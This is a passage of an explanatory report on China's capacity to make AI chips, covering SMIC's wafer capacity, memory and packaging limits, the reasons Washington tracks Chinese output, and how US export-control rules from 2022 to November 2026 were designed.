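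A related weakness is that Chinese-made tools contain foreign parts, so even a plant full of Chinese tools could stop for lack of one component. Patel and colleagues point out that suppliers in countries without matching controls, such as Switzerland, can continue to sell such parts to China.

### Design software and packaging

Chinese designers still rely heavily on chip design software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens of Germany. The software has less effect than memory on how many chips China makes in a given year, because a designer can use one finished design for millions of chips. It matters more for the next generation of chips. Multi-patterning requires software that divides each layer between several masks. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits after 2030, and Epoch AI says this depends on advances in design software that haven't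 happened yet.

Packaging is one of China's strengths. The Chinese companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and China can still import most of the machines needed to bond one die directly onto another. But the larger packages in Huawei's roadmap have more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory. Stacking processors is harder still. Epoch AI calculates that at the defect density of Huawei's phone chips, only about 1 per cent of two-layer stacks of very large dies would work, unless Huawei tested the dies first and stacked only the good ones.

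### What SMIC's total capacity includes

SMIC reported that it could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from about 1.02 million a year earlier. It ran its plants at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. These figures can make it seem that SMIC has a huge amount of capacity for AI chips.

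SMIC's total is given in eight-inch equivalents, but AI chips are made on twelve-inch (300-millimetre) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The total is therefore equal to about 496,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and newer chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, about 12 per cent of that total.

Most of the rest goes to much simpler chips. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue in the quarter, followed by industry and cars at 19.3 per cent, computers and tablets at 18.3 per cent, and smartphones at 14.3 per cent. SMIC does not list AI processors as a separate category. When it talks about AI demand, it often means demand for products other than AI processors. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, gave power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers as examples of AI-related products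 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

Wafer prices suggest the same. ifeng.com (凤凰网) calculates that SMIC earned an average of about $1,008 per eight-inch-equivalent wafer, or roughly $2,270 per twelve-inch wafer. If Huawei really paid TSMC about $170 for each Ascend die, a 7 nm wafer with 40 good dies would have cost about $6,800, three times SMIC's average for a twelve-inch wafer.

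The growth in SMIC's total capacity is also of little help in estimating its advanced capacity. SMIC added the equivalent of about 43,000 twelve-inch wafers a month over the year, but its advanced capacity could have grown enormously or not at all, depending on how much of the addition was for 7 nm chips rather than car chips and display drivers.

### Which limit matters most in 2026?

Memory is the most likely limit on how many high-end AI chips China can make. Epoch AI, Patel and colleagues, and Grunewald and Akula all reach roughly this conclusion, but their findings are not fully independent. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, where Patel works, and Grunewald and Akula also cite SemiAnalysis. The Reuters report is better independent evidence, because CXMT would have little reason to start production at such a low yield if its customers could get enough memory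 elsewhere.

China's negotiators seem to have had the same priority. During trade talks in 2025, they asked the US to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. The negotiators may have thought the other requests were hopeless.

A rough calculation also suggests that SMIC had enough wafers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950 series chips and 430,000 910Cs. At the yields used earlier (about 50 working dies per wafer for the 950 and 14 for the 910C) and a packaging yield of 80 per cent, SMIC would need about 10,900 wafers a month for these chips, less than a fifth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected it to have. If SMIC's advanced capacity were still only 20,000 wafers a month, as CSIS estimated for early 2025, Ascend chips would use more than half of it, and Huawei would have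 to make far fewer phone processors.

The main reason for doubt is that nobody has shown how many Ascend dies SMIC makes, since TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones. If SMIC's yields are much lower than analysts assume, processor dies could run short too, especially now that Huawei has used up much of its supply of TSMC dies.

HBM has also turned out to be a less strict limit than it seemed in 2025. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's higher estimate of 1.5 million depends on the 950PR, which is much less useful for generating text.

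Lithography matters more for the performance of each chip, and it is improving more slowly. Epoch AI expects weak chips to become a bigger part of Huawei's disadvantage by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows. The pace of China's factory expansion after 2028 is much less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that under strict US controls, American computing capacity in 2030 would be 17 times the capacity available to Chinese firms if China's chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows quickly.

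## Why does Washington track it?

US officials and analysts give several reasons for wanting to know how many AI chips China can make. Some worry about the Chinese military, and others about who will build the best AI models. Another concern is whether Huawei could take customers from Nvidia. Assessing each concern requires different facts about Chinese production, so an estimate that settles one argument can be almost irrelevant to another.

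### Chips for the Chinese military

The military argument has three premises: the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI for its weapons and command systems, that AI requires advanced chips, and Chinese plants can't yet supply chips that are good enough. If all three are true, keeping foreign chips and chipmaking tools out of China should slow the PLA's adoption of AI.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission found that China was trying to evade US controls to get chips for "intelligentised warfare", and that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail those of the US companies Nvidia and AMD. The PLA uses "intelligentised warfare" to mean putting AI into weapons, command and control, logistics and "kill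 chains" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it). In a passage that appears in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon wrote that China expects this kind of warfare to be the next military revolution.

Much of the public evidence comes from procurement documents. The commission based its claim about Nvidia chips on an April study by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, according to SANA, Syria's state news agency. CSET examined thousands of public PLA documents, which Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes as "unusually direct evidence" of the PLA's AI spending. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reports that military-linked units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development.

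Like a chip plant's tender, a procurement document doesn't prove delivery, and it doesn't show how the chips were used. Some of these requests may also have been for chips that most Chinese customers could legally buy at the time, because the US didn't restrict the A100 until 2022 and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules.

The evidence that particular institutions obtained chips is somewhat better. Newtalk reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought H200s and rented computing power. Feith told the Senate about a Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA had bought servers from the American company Super Micro. A supercomputing centre in Jinan still gets Nvidia products despite US sanctions, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products*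 (2026). But universities and supercomputing centres also do civilian work, so a purchase alone doesn't show whether the chips helped to develop a weapon.

The same is true of rented computing power. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that a lab with military ties may have used Megaspeed's chips through Alibaba. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Alibaba denies that it provides services to the military.

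The commission found that the PLA uses AI. According to SANA, PLA exercises in 2026 included AI that recognised targets, assigned weapons to them and helped commanders make decisions. None of the press accounts of the commission's findings connects these systems to Nvidia chips. There is good public evidence that the PLA uses AI and has tried to buy from Nvidia, but only weak evidence that Nvidia chips have made its weapons better.

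One objection is that an army needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry and can take priority over commercial buyers. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in a year, the government could still reserve tens of thousands for the PLA. Chinese researchers also say drones lack realistic and varied training data, and more chips wouldn't directly solve that problem.

China's AI chip output matters more if the PLA adapts the large models that Chinese companies train, since training them takes much more computing power. Pottinger (2026), deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that H200 sales would improve China's nuclear weapons, cyber operations, drones and much else. His prediction depends largely on a broader claim about AI.

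### Keeping a lead in AI

The broader claim is that computing power determines how fast AI advances, so limiting a rival's supply of chips slows its progress. Training larger models takes more calculations, and researchers also need chips for experiments.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave an influential version of this argument in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the US had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools three weeks later.

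When the US aimed to stay two generations ahead of China, officials mainly had to know which process node China had reached, and could then allow sales of anything old enough. Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead meant they also had to know how much China could make and which foreign inputs it still depended on.

The Trump administration adopted much the same aim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Feith, the plan was to deny foreign adversaries advanced AI computing power and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including key subsystems. The administration also planned to press allies to match US controls instead of selling China what American firms couldn't, and to promote exports of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. It has since allowed some H200 sales to China, which Feith considers a departure from the plan.

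Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from Chinese developers. Pottinger cites several who spoke at Tsinghua University in January 2026. Alibaba's Lin Junyang said that because of the gap in computing power, there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tencent's Yao Shunyu called production capacity the main bottleneck. Both worked for companies that wanted more chips, so they had some reason to emphasise the shortage.

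In November 2026, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, then said that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and release updates late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

Chinese labs have for some time been only around six months behind American ones, despite having much less computing power. Some may have stayed this close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation doesn't fully explain their progress and that they have also made real innovations. The gap could now grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much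 of the increase is due to scarcer chips, because American labs have also made distillation harder.

Domestic production is also only part of China's supply of computing power. The Institute for Progress, cited in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that rented foreign computing power makes up nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips another fifth. Feith put smuggled chips at about a third. So an official who knew Huawei's output exactly could still badly underestimate the computing power available to Chinese labs.

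The commission's own staff have questioned how much a lead in training would achieve. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that openly available models reduce the computing power needed to deploy AI, so Chinese factories can use them to collect industrial data without the newest chips. Controls on training could therefore succeed and still not prevent China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing.

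### AI that does AI research

By late 2026, much of the debate was about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group points out that labs have done this in a limited way for years, for example to write code and optimise chip operations. In the full version, which isn't yet possible, models would build their successors without human help.

AI that can do AI research could make a temporary lead decisive. A lab with more chips could run more copies of that AI and more experiments at the same time. The resulting model would be a better researcher, so the lab could develop the next one sooner. If each round were faster than the last, a lab that started six months early could be far ahead by the time its rival began.

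The argument depends on three further assumptions. Computing power has to be the main limit on research, rather than data or slow experiments in the physical world. The gains can't shrink too quickly from one round to the next. The leader also has to prevent its rival from stealing or distilling the new models, or it could soon lose its lead.

Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think the US has a limited window in which to use its advantage, according to Rhodium Group. They also argue that if the technology is dangerous enough that American labs should slow down, the US can accept that only if China slows down too. Opponents, including Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, see self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI and expect tighter controls to make China self-reliant sooner. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes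 with Chinese labs and Nvidia sells chips.

Nobody can settle this by observation yet, because no lab has reached full self-improvement. But the answer affects which estimates of Chinese production matter. If a lead could become decisive within a year or two, Washington should care most about the chips China can get by 2027 or 2028, whether it makes, smuggles or rents them. A Chinese EUV machine arriving in 2030 would be too late to make much difference. If the effects are gradual, China has time to build better tools and more plants, and forecasts for the 2030s become much more important.

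### Can China replace what it can't buy?

Refusing to sell China chips achieves less if China can make its own, which is the most direct reason to estimate Chinese production. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give some idea of how much that production matters. They compare the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese firms. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the strict one, the US enforces its controls on rented computing power and smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licences.

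| Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2030, looser policy | US advantage in 2030, strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, but increase it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly. Chinese production also matters more under strict controls, because Chinese firms then have fewer other sources of computing power.

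The scenarios treat US policy and Chinese production as independent, but policy may affect production. Huang argues that strict controls make fast growth more likely, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and other industries without comparable US controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. China had put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014, according to Pottinger, before it set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025.

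Feith's examples show that China doesn't need American controls as a reason to build an industry, but they leave open whether controls affect how fast it builds one. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the German think tank MERICS, which studies China, finds that the emphasis on self-reliance in AI is fairly recent. Chinese official documents called for international cooperation before the US began to restrict China's AI progress. The finding is about AI policy as a whole, so it is compatible with an older plan for chips.

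### Foreign markets and Chinese dependence

Washington also worries that Huawei could equip data centres in other countries. Governments and companies that build on its Ascend chips also adopt its software, CANN, and would have to rewrite programs and retrain staff to switch to another supplier. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion newsletter from Dossier, argues that if a country such as Saudi Arabia or Indonesia adopted Huawei's chips, it wouldn't return to American hardware for at least a decade.

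Huawei would need spare chips to do this, and it can't yet supply all its Chinese customers. The risk is therefore greater in later years, unless Beijing decides to export some chips at the expense of Chinese buyers. China could also compete abroad without exporting many chips. Feith warns that American chips would help Chinese firms build stronger cloud services and sell AI infrastructure to other countries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that US policy focuses too much on chips, cloud services and models while China concentrates on putting AI to use.

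Some people want to sell more chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. They assume that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, that sales would take customers and revenue from Huawei, and that Washington could later use that dependence as leverage. The first assumption is well supported, since Chinese buyers have gone to considerable trouble and expense to smuggle Nvidia's chips. Many also rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them.

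The weak point is that Beijing can refuse to let the dependence develop. Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told state media in January 2026 that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Leverage also depends on whether Chinese companies rent or own the chips they use. The US can cut off a company that rents chips in an American-run data centre, but it can't take back chips that a company already owns.

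### How Beijing describes the controls

Chinese leaders describe the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development, and rarely as a limit on its armed forces. Buckley and Barnes report that in January 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to solve the "chokehold" problems facing future industries as quickly as possible. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, calls his agency's response an "anti-blockade struggle". In 2024 the ministry accused the United States and other Western countries of trying to "lock us in at the low-end" of technology.

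This description has some basis. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in whole areas of technology, and the controls also stop purely civilian companies from buying advanced chips. But the ministry's conduct gives Washington reason to be suspicious. Current and former officials from several countries, speaking anonymously, told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry has worked for at least two years to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. China has dismissed as "pure fabrication" the related allegation that a businesswoman spied on Huang for the ministry.

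Beijing has responded by promoting domestic production. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives top priority to "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). "Full-chain" means progress at every stage of the industry, rather than fixes for individual shortages.

Chinese statements can mislead anyone who uses them to estimate chip output. An industry analyst in Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* claims that domestic chips and models can meet market demand. The article's main evidence is that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had made their chips compatible with a new SenseTime model by the day of its release. That is useful for judging software, but it doesn't show how many chips anyone can buy. But Xi had told the Politburo in April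 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. State media have reason to reassure Chinese customers and discourage Washington, while Xi was trying to get officials to work harder.

### One estimate, opposite policies

A low estimate of China's AI chip output can support either tighter or looser controls. Feith cites low estimates to argue that the controls work and that Congress should strengthen them. Someone who accepts the same figures could reply that Huawei is no threat to American companies, so new restrictions would reduce US toolmakers' sales for little benefit.

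People also disagree about which policy high estimates support. Nvidia's high figures for Huawei suggest that refusing to sell chips to China is futile. High output could also mean that China has bought too many foreign chipmaking tools and that Washington should restrict sales of those tools more tightly. Feith thinks the tools may be the most important export-control issue because they let China make its own chips later.

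To choose between these readings, officials need to know what the output depends on. Suppose China makes a million AI chips in a year. If most contain stockpiled Korean memory and come from plants full of Dutch and American machines, tighter controls on memory, spare parts and servicing could still reduce future production. If Chinese suppliers provide nearly everything, those controls would achieve much less. Officials also need to estimate what China would have made without any controls, which they can't learn by counting chips or machines.

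The commission wants Congress to require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that sales to China won't use up advanced wafer, HBM or packaging capacity the US needs, according to Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service. The test wouldn't depend on how many chips China makes, so a sale could fail it even if Huawei had plenty of its own.

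## How does an assessment become an export control?

The power to restrict AI chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department exercises most of it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Act lists factors officials must weigh, and China's own chipmaking affects several of them, but officials don't have to publish an estimate of China's capacity. When BIS explained its main chip rules of 2022 to 2025, it gave military and technological reasons, not a count of the AI chips China could make. Outsiders mostly have to infer the estimates' role from a rule's timing, its design and what officials said elsewhere.

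### What the 2018 Act asks officials to weigh

Under the Act's statement of policy, the US should use export controls only after considering their effect on its economy, and only as far as necessary. The permitted purposes include furthering US foreign policy and withholding goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The Act also treats technological leadership as part of national security. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the Act's finding that the US must "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors".

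The Act deals most directly with foreign production through its provisions on foreign availability. Commerce must have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is as good as the controlled one, and whether there is enough of it to make the control ineffective. Under its regulations, BIS assesses whether the country can actually get the item, whether it comes from a non-US source, whether its quality is comparable, and whether the quantity is sufficient. An item made inside the country counts as available, so Huawei's chips could in principle qualify.

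For China, the regulations define a sufficient quantity as enough to meet the country's military needs, which is far less than its whole market would buy. If the Chinese military needed 20,000 AI chips a year, the lowest official estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, 200,000 chips, would be ten times that. By this standard, the differences between published estimates hardly matter, and the argument would be about quality, meaning whether a Huawei chip matches the controlled American one in function, performance, maintainability and service life.

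That argument may never take place, though, because the foreign-availability regulations cover items that BIS controls for national security, and it controls AI chips under a separate heading, "regional stability". A chip company therefore probably can't use the procedure to challenge the AI chip rules, even though BIS repeatedly cites national security when it explains them. BIS doesn't appear to have published a formal foreign-availability assessment of AI chips. Even where the procedure applies, the President can keep a control after a finding of foreign availability while the US negotiates with the supplier's government. Negotiations might work with the Dutch government, but the US would seem to have little to negotiate with China if the supplier were SMIC.

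The Act also exempts export controls from most of the ordinary law on federal rulemaking. BIS doesn't have to invite comments before a rule takes effect, and courts can't review the rule under the usual standards, which often require an agency to show its evidence. BIS issued most of the chip rules as "interim final" rules, which take effect before it collects comments. In its comments on the October 2022 rule, SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, asked BIS to take more account of the harm caused by complexity, uncertainty and burden. BIS could leave the rule unchanged despite such comments. It can also rely on classified intelligence without describing it, which protects sources but makes it very hard for anyone to check its reasoning.

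### Who decides

Commerce makes the rules in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. An executive order sets out the steps for licences. Commerce refers an application to the other three departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, who comes from Commerce, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the President. Officials can use an assessment at any of these stages. If Defense Department analysts think that SMIC can't make anything comparable to the chip in question, the department can give that as its reason for recommending a denial, and the public will probably never see it.

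The same four departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decide which companies are on the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote, so in principle the others can outvote Commerce. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

Commerce seems to have been able to hold up an addition to the list for months. The company was Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips and that officials suspect of diverting some to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that State, Defense, the Treasury and the US Trade Representative had all wanted to list the company for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, found that Commerce had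 added no company to the list in more than a year. Their unnamed sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared a listing would escalate the trade war with China. Commerce denied their account of a confrontation between Lutnick and Bessent, and Curi and Caputo don't report whether the committee ever voted.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a joint statement in which Commerce and the Justice Department gave a different account. They said Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025 and carried out checks at Megaspeed with the Singapore police before Justice took the lead. Both accounts could be true, since a department can investigate a company while resisting a public listing. In either case, several departments agreed that the company was a risk, but their assessment didn't lead to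 an export control.

### Turning a process node into a legal threshold

One way for an assessment to enter a rule is as a number. In October 2022 BIS restricted supplies to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips, which it defined as:

- logic chips made on a process of 16 or 14 nm or below, or with the non-planar transistors that such processes use
- flash memory with 128 or more layers
- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nm or less

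If exporters know that an item will help make advanced chips at a Chinese plant, they need a licence even for goods that anyone else in China could buy freely. If they can't tell what the plant makes, they need one only for a shorter list of chipmaking equipment and materials. Exporters therefore have to assess each plant themselves. SiEn and Pensun seem to have exploited this weakness when they told American toolmakers that they would make only less advanced chips.

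BIS said it wanted to restrict exports that would advance "China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". It gave no estimate of how many advanced wafers China was processing, but the thresholds were close to what Chinese companies could do at the time. TechInsights had reported in July 2022 that SMIC was already making a simple 7 nm chip, YMTC was making 128-layer flash memory, and CXMT's DRAM was at about 19 nm. Officials probably considered these companies' capabilities when they chose the thresholds. Since SMIC had already passed the logic threshold, the rule could only stop it from expanding and improving its advanced production.

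Later changes to the DRAM definition suggest the same. In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch test with new tests, including one for memory cells with an area below 0.0019 square micrometres. Six weeks later it raised that limit to 0.0026, which brought older and less dense memory under the control. The most obvious explanation, though it is an inference, is that somebody had noticed that CXMT's production fell outside the December definition.

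The chip thresholds of October 2023 depend much less on Chinese manufacturing. The main one is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the limit. BIS had set the same limit on computing power in 2022, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, an A100 with slower connections. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed condition and added the limits on performance density.

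The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the revisions would protect US security by "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes them as closing loopholes in the previous year's rules. The assessment behind the change was therefore mostly about what Nvidia was selling and Chinese companies were buying, which didn't require knowing SMIC's yield. In the companion rule on chipmaking tools, BIS justified the controls by citing military uses of advanced chips, including "cognitive electronic warfare, radar, signals, intelligence, and jamming", according to the Federal Register. These describe what chips could do for the Chinese military, which doesn't depend on how many chips China makes.

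### Naming plants and companies

An assessment can also lead BIS to put a particular company on the Entity List, with restrictions that can depend on the process node. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and reviewed other items case by case. The word "uniquely" greatly weakened the control, because a plant can use most etching or deposition machines for 7 nm chips as well as for 28 nm ones. The October 2022 rule avoided this problem by basing the restriction on what the plant makes instead of what the machine is for.

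BIS used the Entity List on a much larger scale in its December 2024 package, adding 140 entities and changing 14 existing entries. The new entities were in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to Holland & Knight (2024), so the list also reached Chinese companies' foreign branches and suppliers. Most were toolmakers, but they also included SiEn and Pensun, which finished selling their American machines to SMIC a few weeks after the listing, according to CSIS's sources. An Entity List entry can stop new foreign equipment from reaching a company, but it does little about machines already in China.

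These additions are the clearest sign that officials use detailed assessments of the Chinese industry, because naming more than a hundred toolmakers requires some knowledge of who supplies whom. It is not known where BIS got this information. It could have come from licence applications, intelligence, Chinese company registers or think-tank research, and BIS probably used all of them.

BIS can also restrict exports to a company when it can't get enough information to judge it. In October 2022 BIS made clear that it could tighten controls on a company if a foreign government prevented American officials from checking how the company used its imports, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Beijing had often delayed such checks, and the policy gave Chinese companies a reason to press Beijing to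 allow them.

### Going after a missing input

The December 2024 control on HBM fits the published assessments of Chinese production better than any other rule. Every advanced AI chip needed HBM, China made almost none, and three companies made nearly all of the world's supply. BIS set the threshold at two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory area, low enough to cover all the HBM then in production.

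Two of those three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, so a control on American exports alone would have failed the foreign-availability test immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore extended US jurisdiction to memory made abroad with American technology. Such a rule can remove foreign availability by law, at least while foreign companies comply, but it can't stop a Chinese supplier from using machines it already has. How long the HBM control will work therefore depends heavily on CXMT's progress.

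The same package controlled 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair "its development of an indigenous semiconductor industry". The second aim comes closer than the other stated reasons to an assessment of Chinese chipmaking, because officials must judge what an industry lacks to decide how to impair it. The stated aims don't include an estimate of how many chips the HBM control would stop China from making.

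### Finding a way around the rules

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule telling foundries to check their customers more carefully. BIS said it was responding to "requests from the public" for more due-diligence procedures, and that the rule would protect national security and help foundries and packaging companies comply. Three months earlier, TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, which had ordered the Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List the same week it issued the rule. The rule's timing and content make it very likely that the discovery of these dies led to it, although BIS's stated reason doesn't mention them.

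The most influential piece of evidence may have been a teardown of a Huawei product, which had little to do with the capacity models behind most estimates of Chinese output. The teardown was also much harder to dispute than a yield figure from an anonymous source.

The rule required foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm process or newer was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer, if the foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if an approved packaging company made that attestation. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, so BIS built into the rule a forecast of how quickly transistor counts in ordinary chips would grow.

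It is worth checking whether this would have caught the Huawei dies. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, and each die measured about 666 square millimetres:

91 million × 666 ≈ 61 billion transistors

That is twice the limit, so the rule would have kept TSMC from using the attestation, whatever Sophgo had told it about the chip's purpose. The Sophgo case apparently prompted the rule.

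### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its next major rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. It has two main provisions on Chinese access to computing power, one for foundries and one for data centres.

The rule removes both attestations for certain designers, as The National Law Review (2026) explains. This applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in one of several other groups of countries, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. For example, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent might order a chip with 20 billion transistors from a foundry in Taiwan. Before November, the foundry could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and treat the chip as unrestricted. Now, even if it attests to the count, the foundry generally needs a licence unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer.

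The rule also requires a licence when a foundry or packaging company transfers a restricted AI chip to any destination for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. This affects designers in friendly countries such as Israel. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. In April, according to the Federal Register, BIS had extended the deadline for applying for approved status to the end of 2026.

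Before the rule, members of Congress had raised the risk from Chinese-owned chip designers abroad. At a July 2026 hearing on BIS's budget, Representative Young Kim raised concerns about Chinese companies getting AI chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries, according to a press release from her office (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). The rule tightened controls in this area four months later, but a link between the two is only an inference.

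The data-centre provision requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so the threshold equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a rounded figure of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 for newer Nvidia chips, which implies a TPP of about 36,000 per chip.

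BIS adds up the access at "linked" data centres, which are sites that share work as a single system. If a company gives Chinese customers access to 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another, neither site exceeds the threshold alone. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the company needs a licence. Otherwise this provision doesn't apply, though others might.

The threshold is low, at less than 0.3 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a licence. BIS's announcement doesn't explain the choice of 12 million. Officials may have wanted to allow small projects but prevent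 the training of large models, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that much hardware would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, slightly below the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers' owners, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use. The licence requirement doesn't apply to systems that only recommend products or content, as shopping and video apps do, if the supplier files a report.

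WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for all of its rule on remote access to advanced computing. BIS had long advised that selling computing power over a network wasn't an export. It had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. A legal challenge to the rule would probably be about what the 2018 Act allows, and BIS may never have to defend an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS didn't quantify the problem.

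Chips for American-owned data centres in the five newly controlled countries don't need a licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity, the buyer and any further end users. After a year, BIS should have a fairly detailed record of how much computing power American companies have installed there. This will help with estimates of the total computing power within reach of Chinese companies, though it won't provide any information about SMIC.

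### Who wrote the rule?

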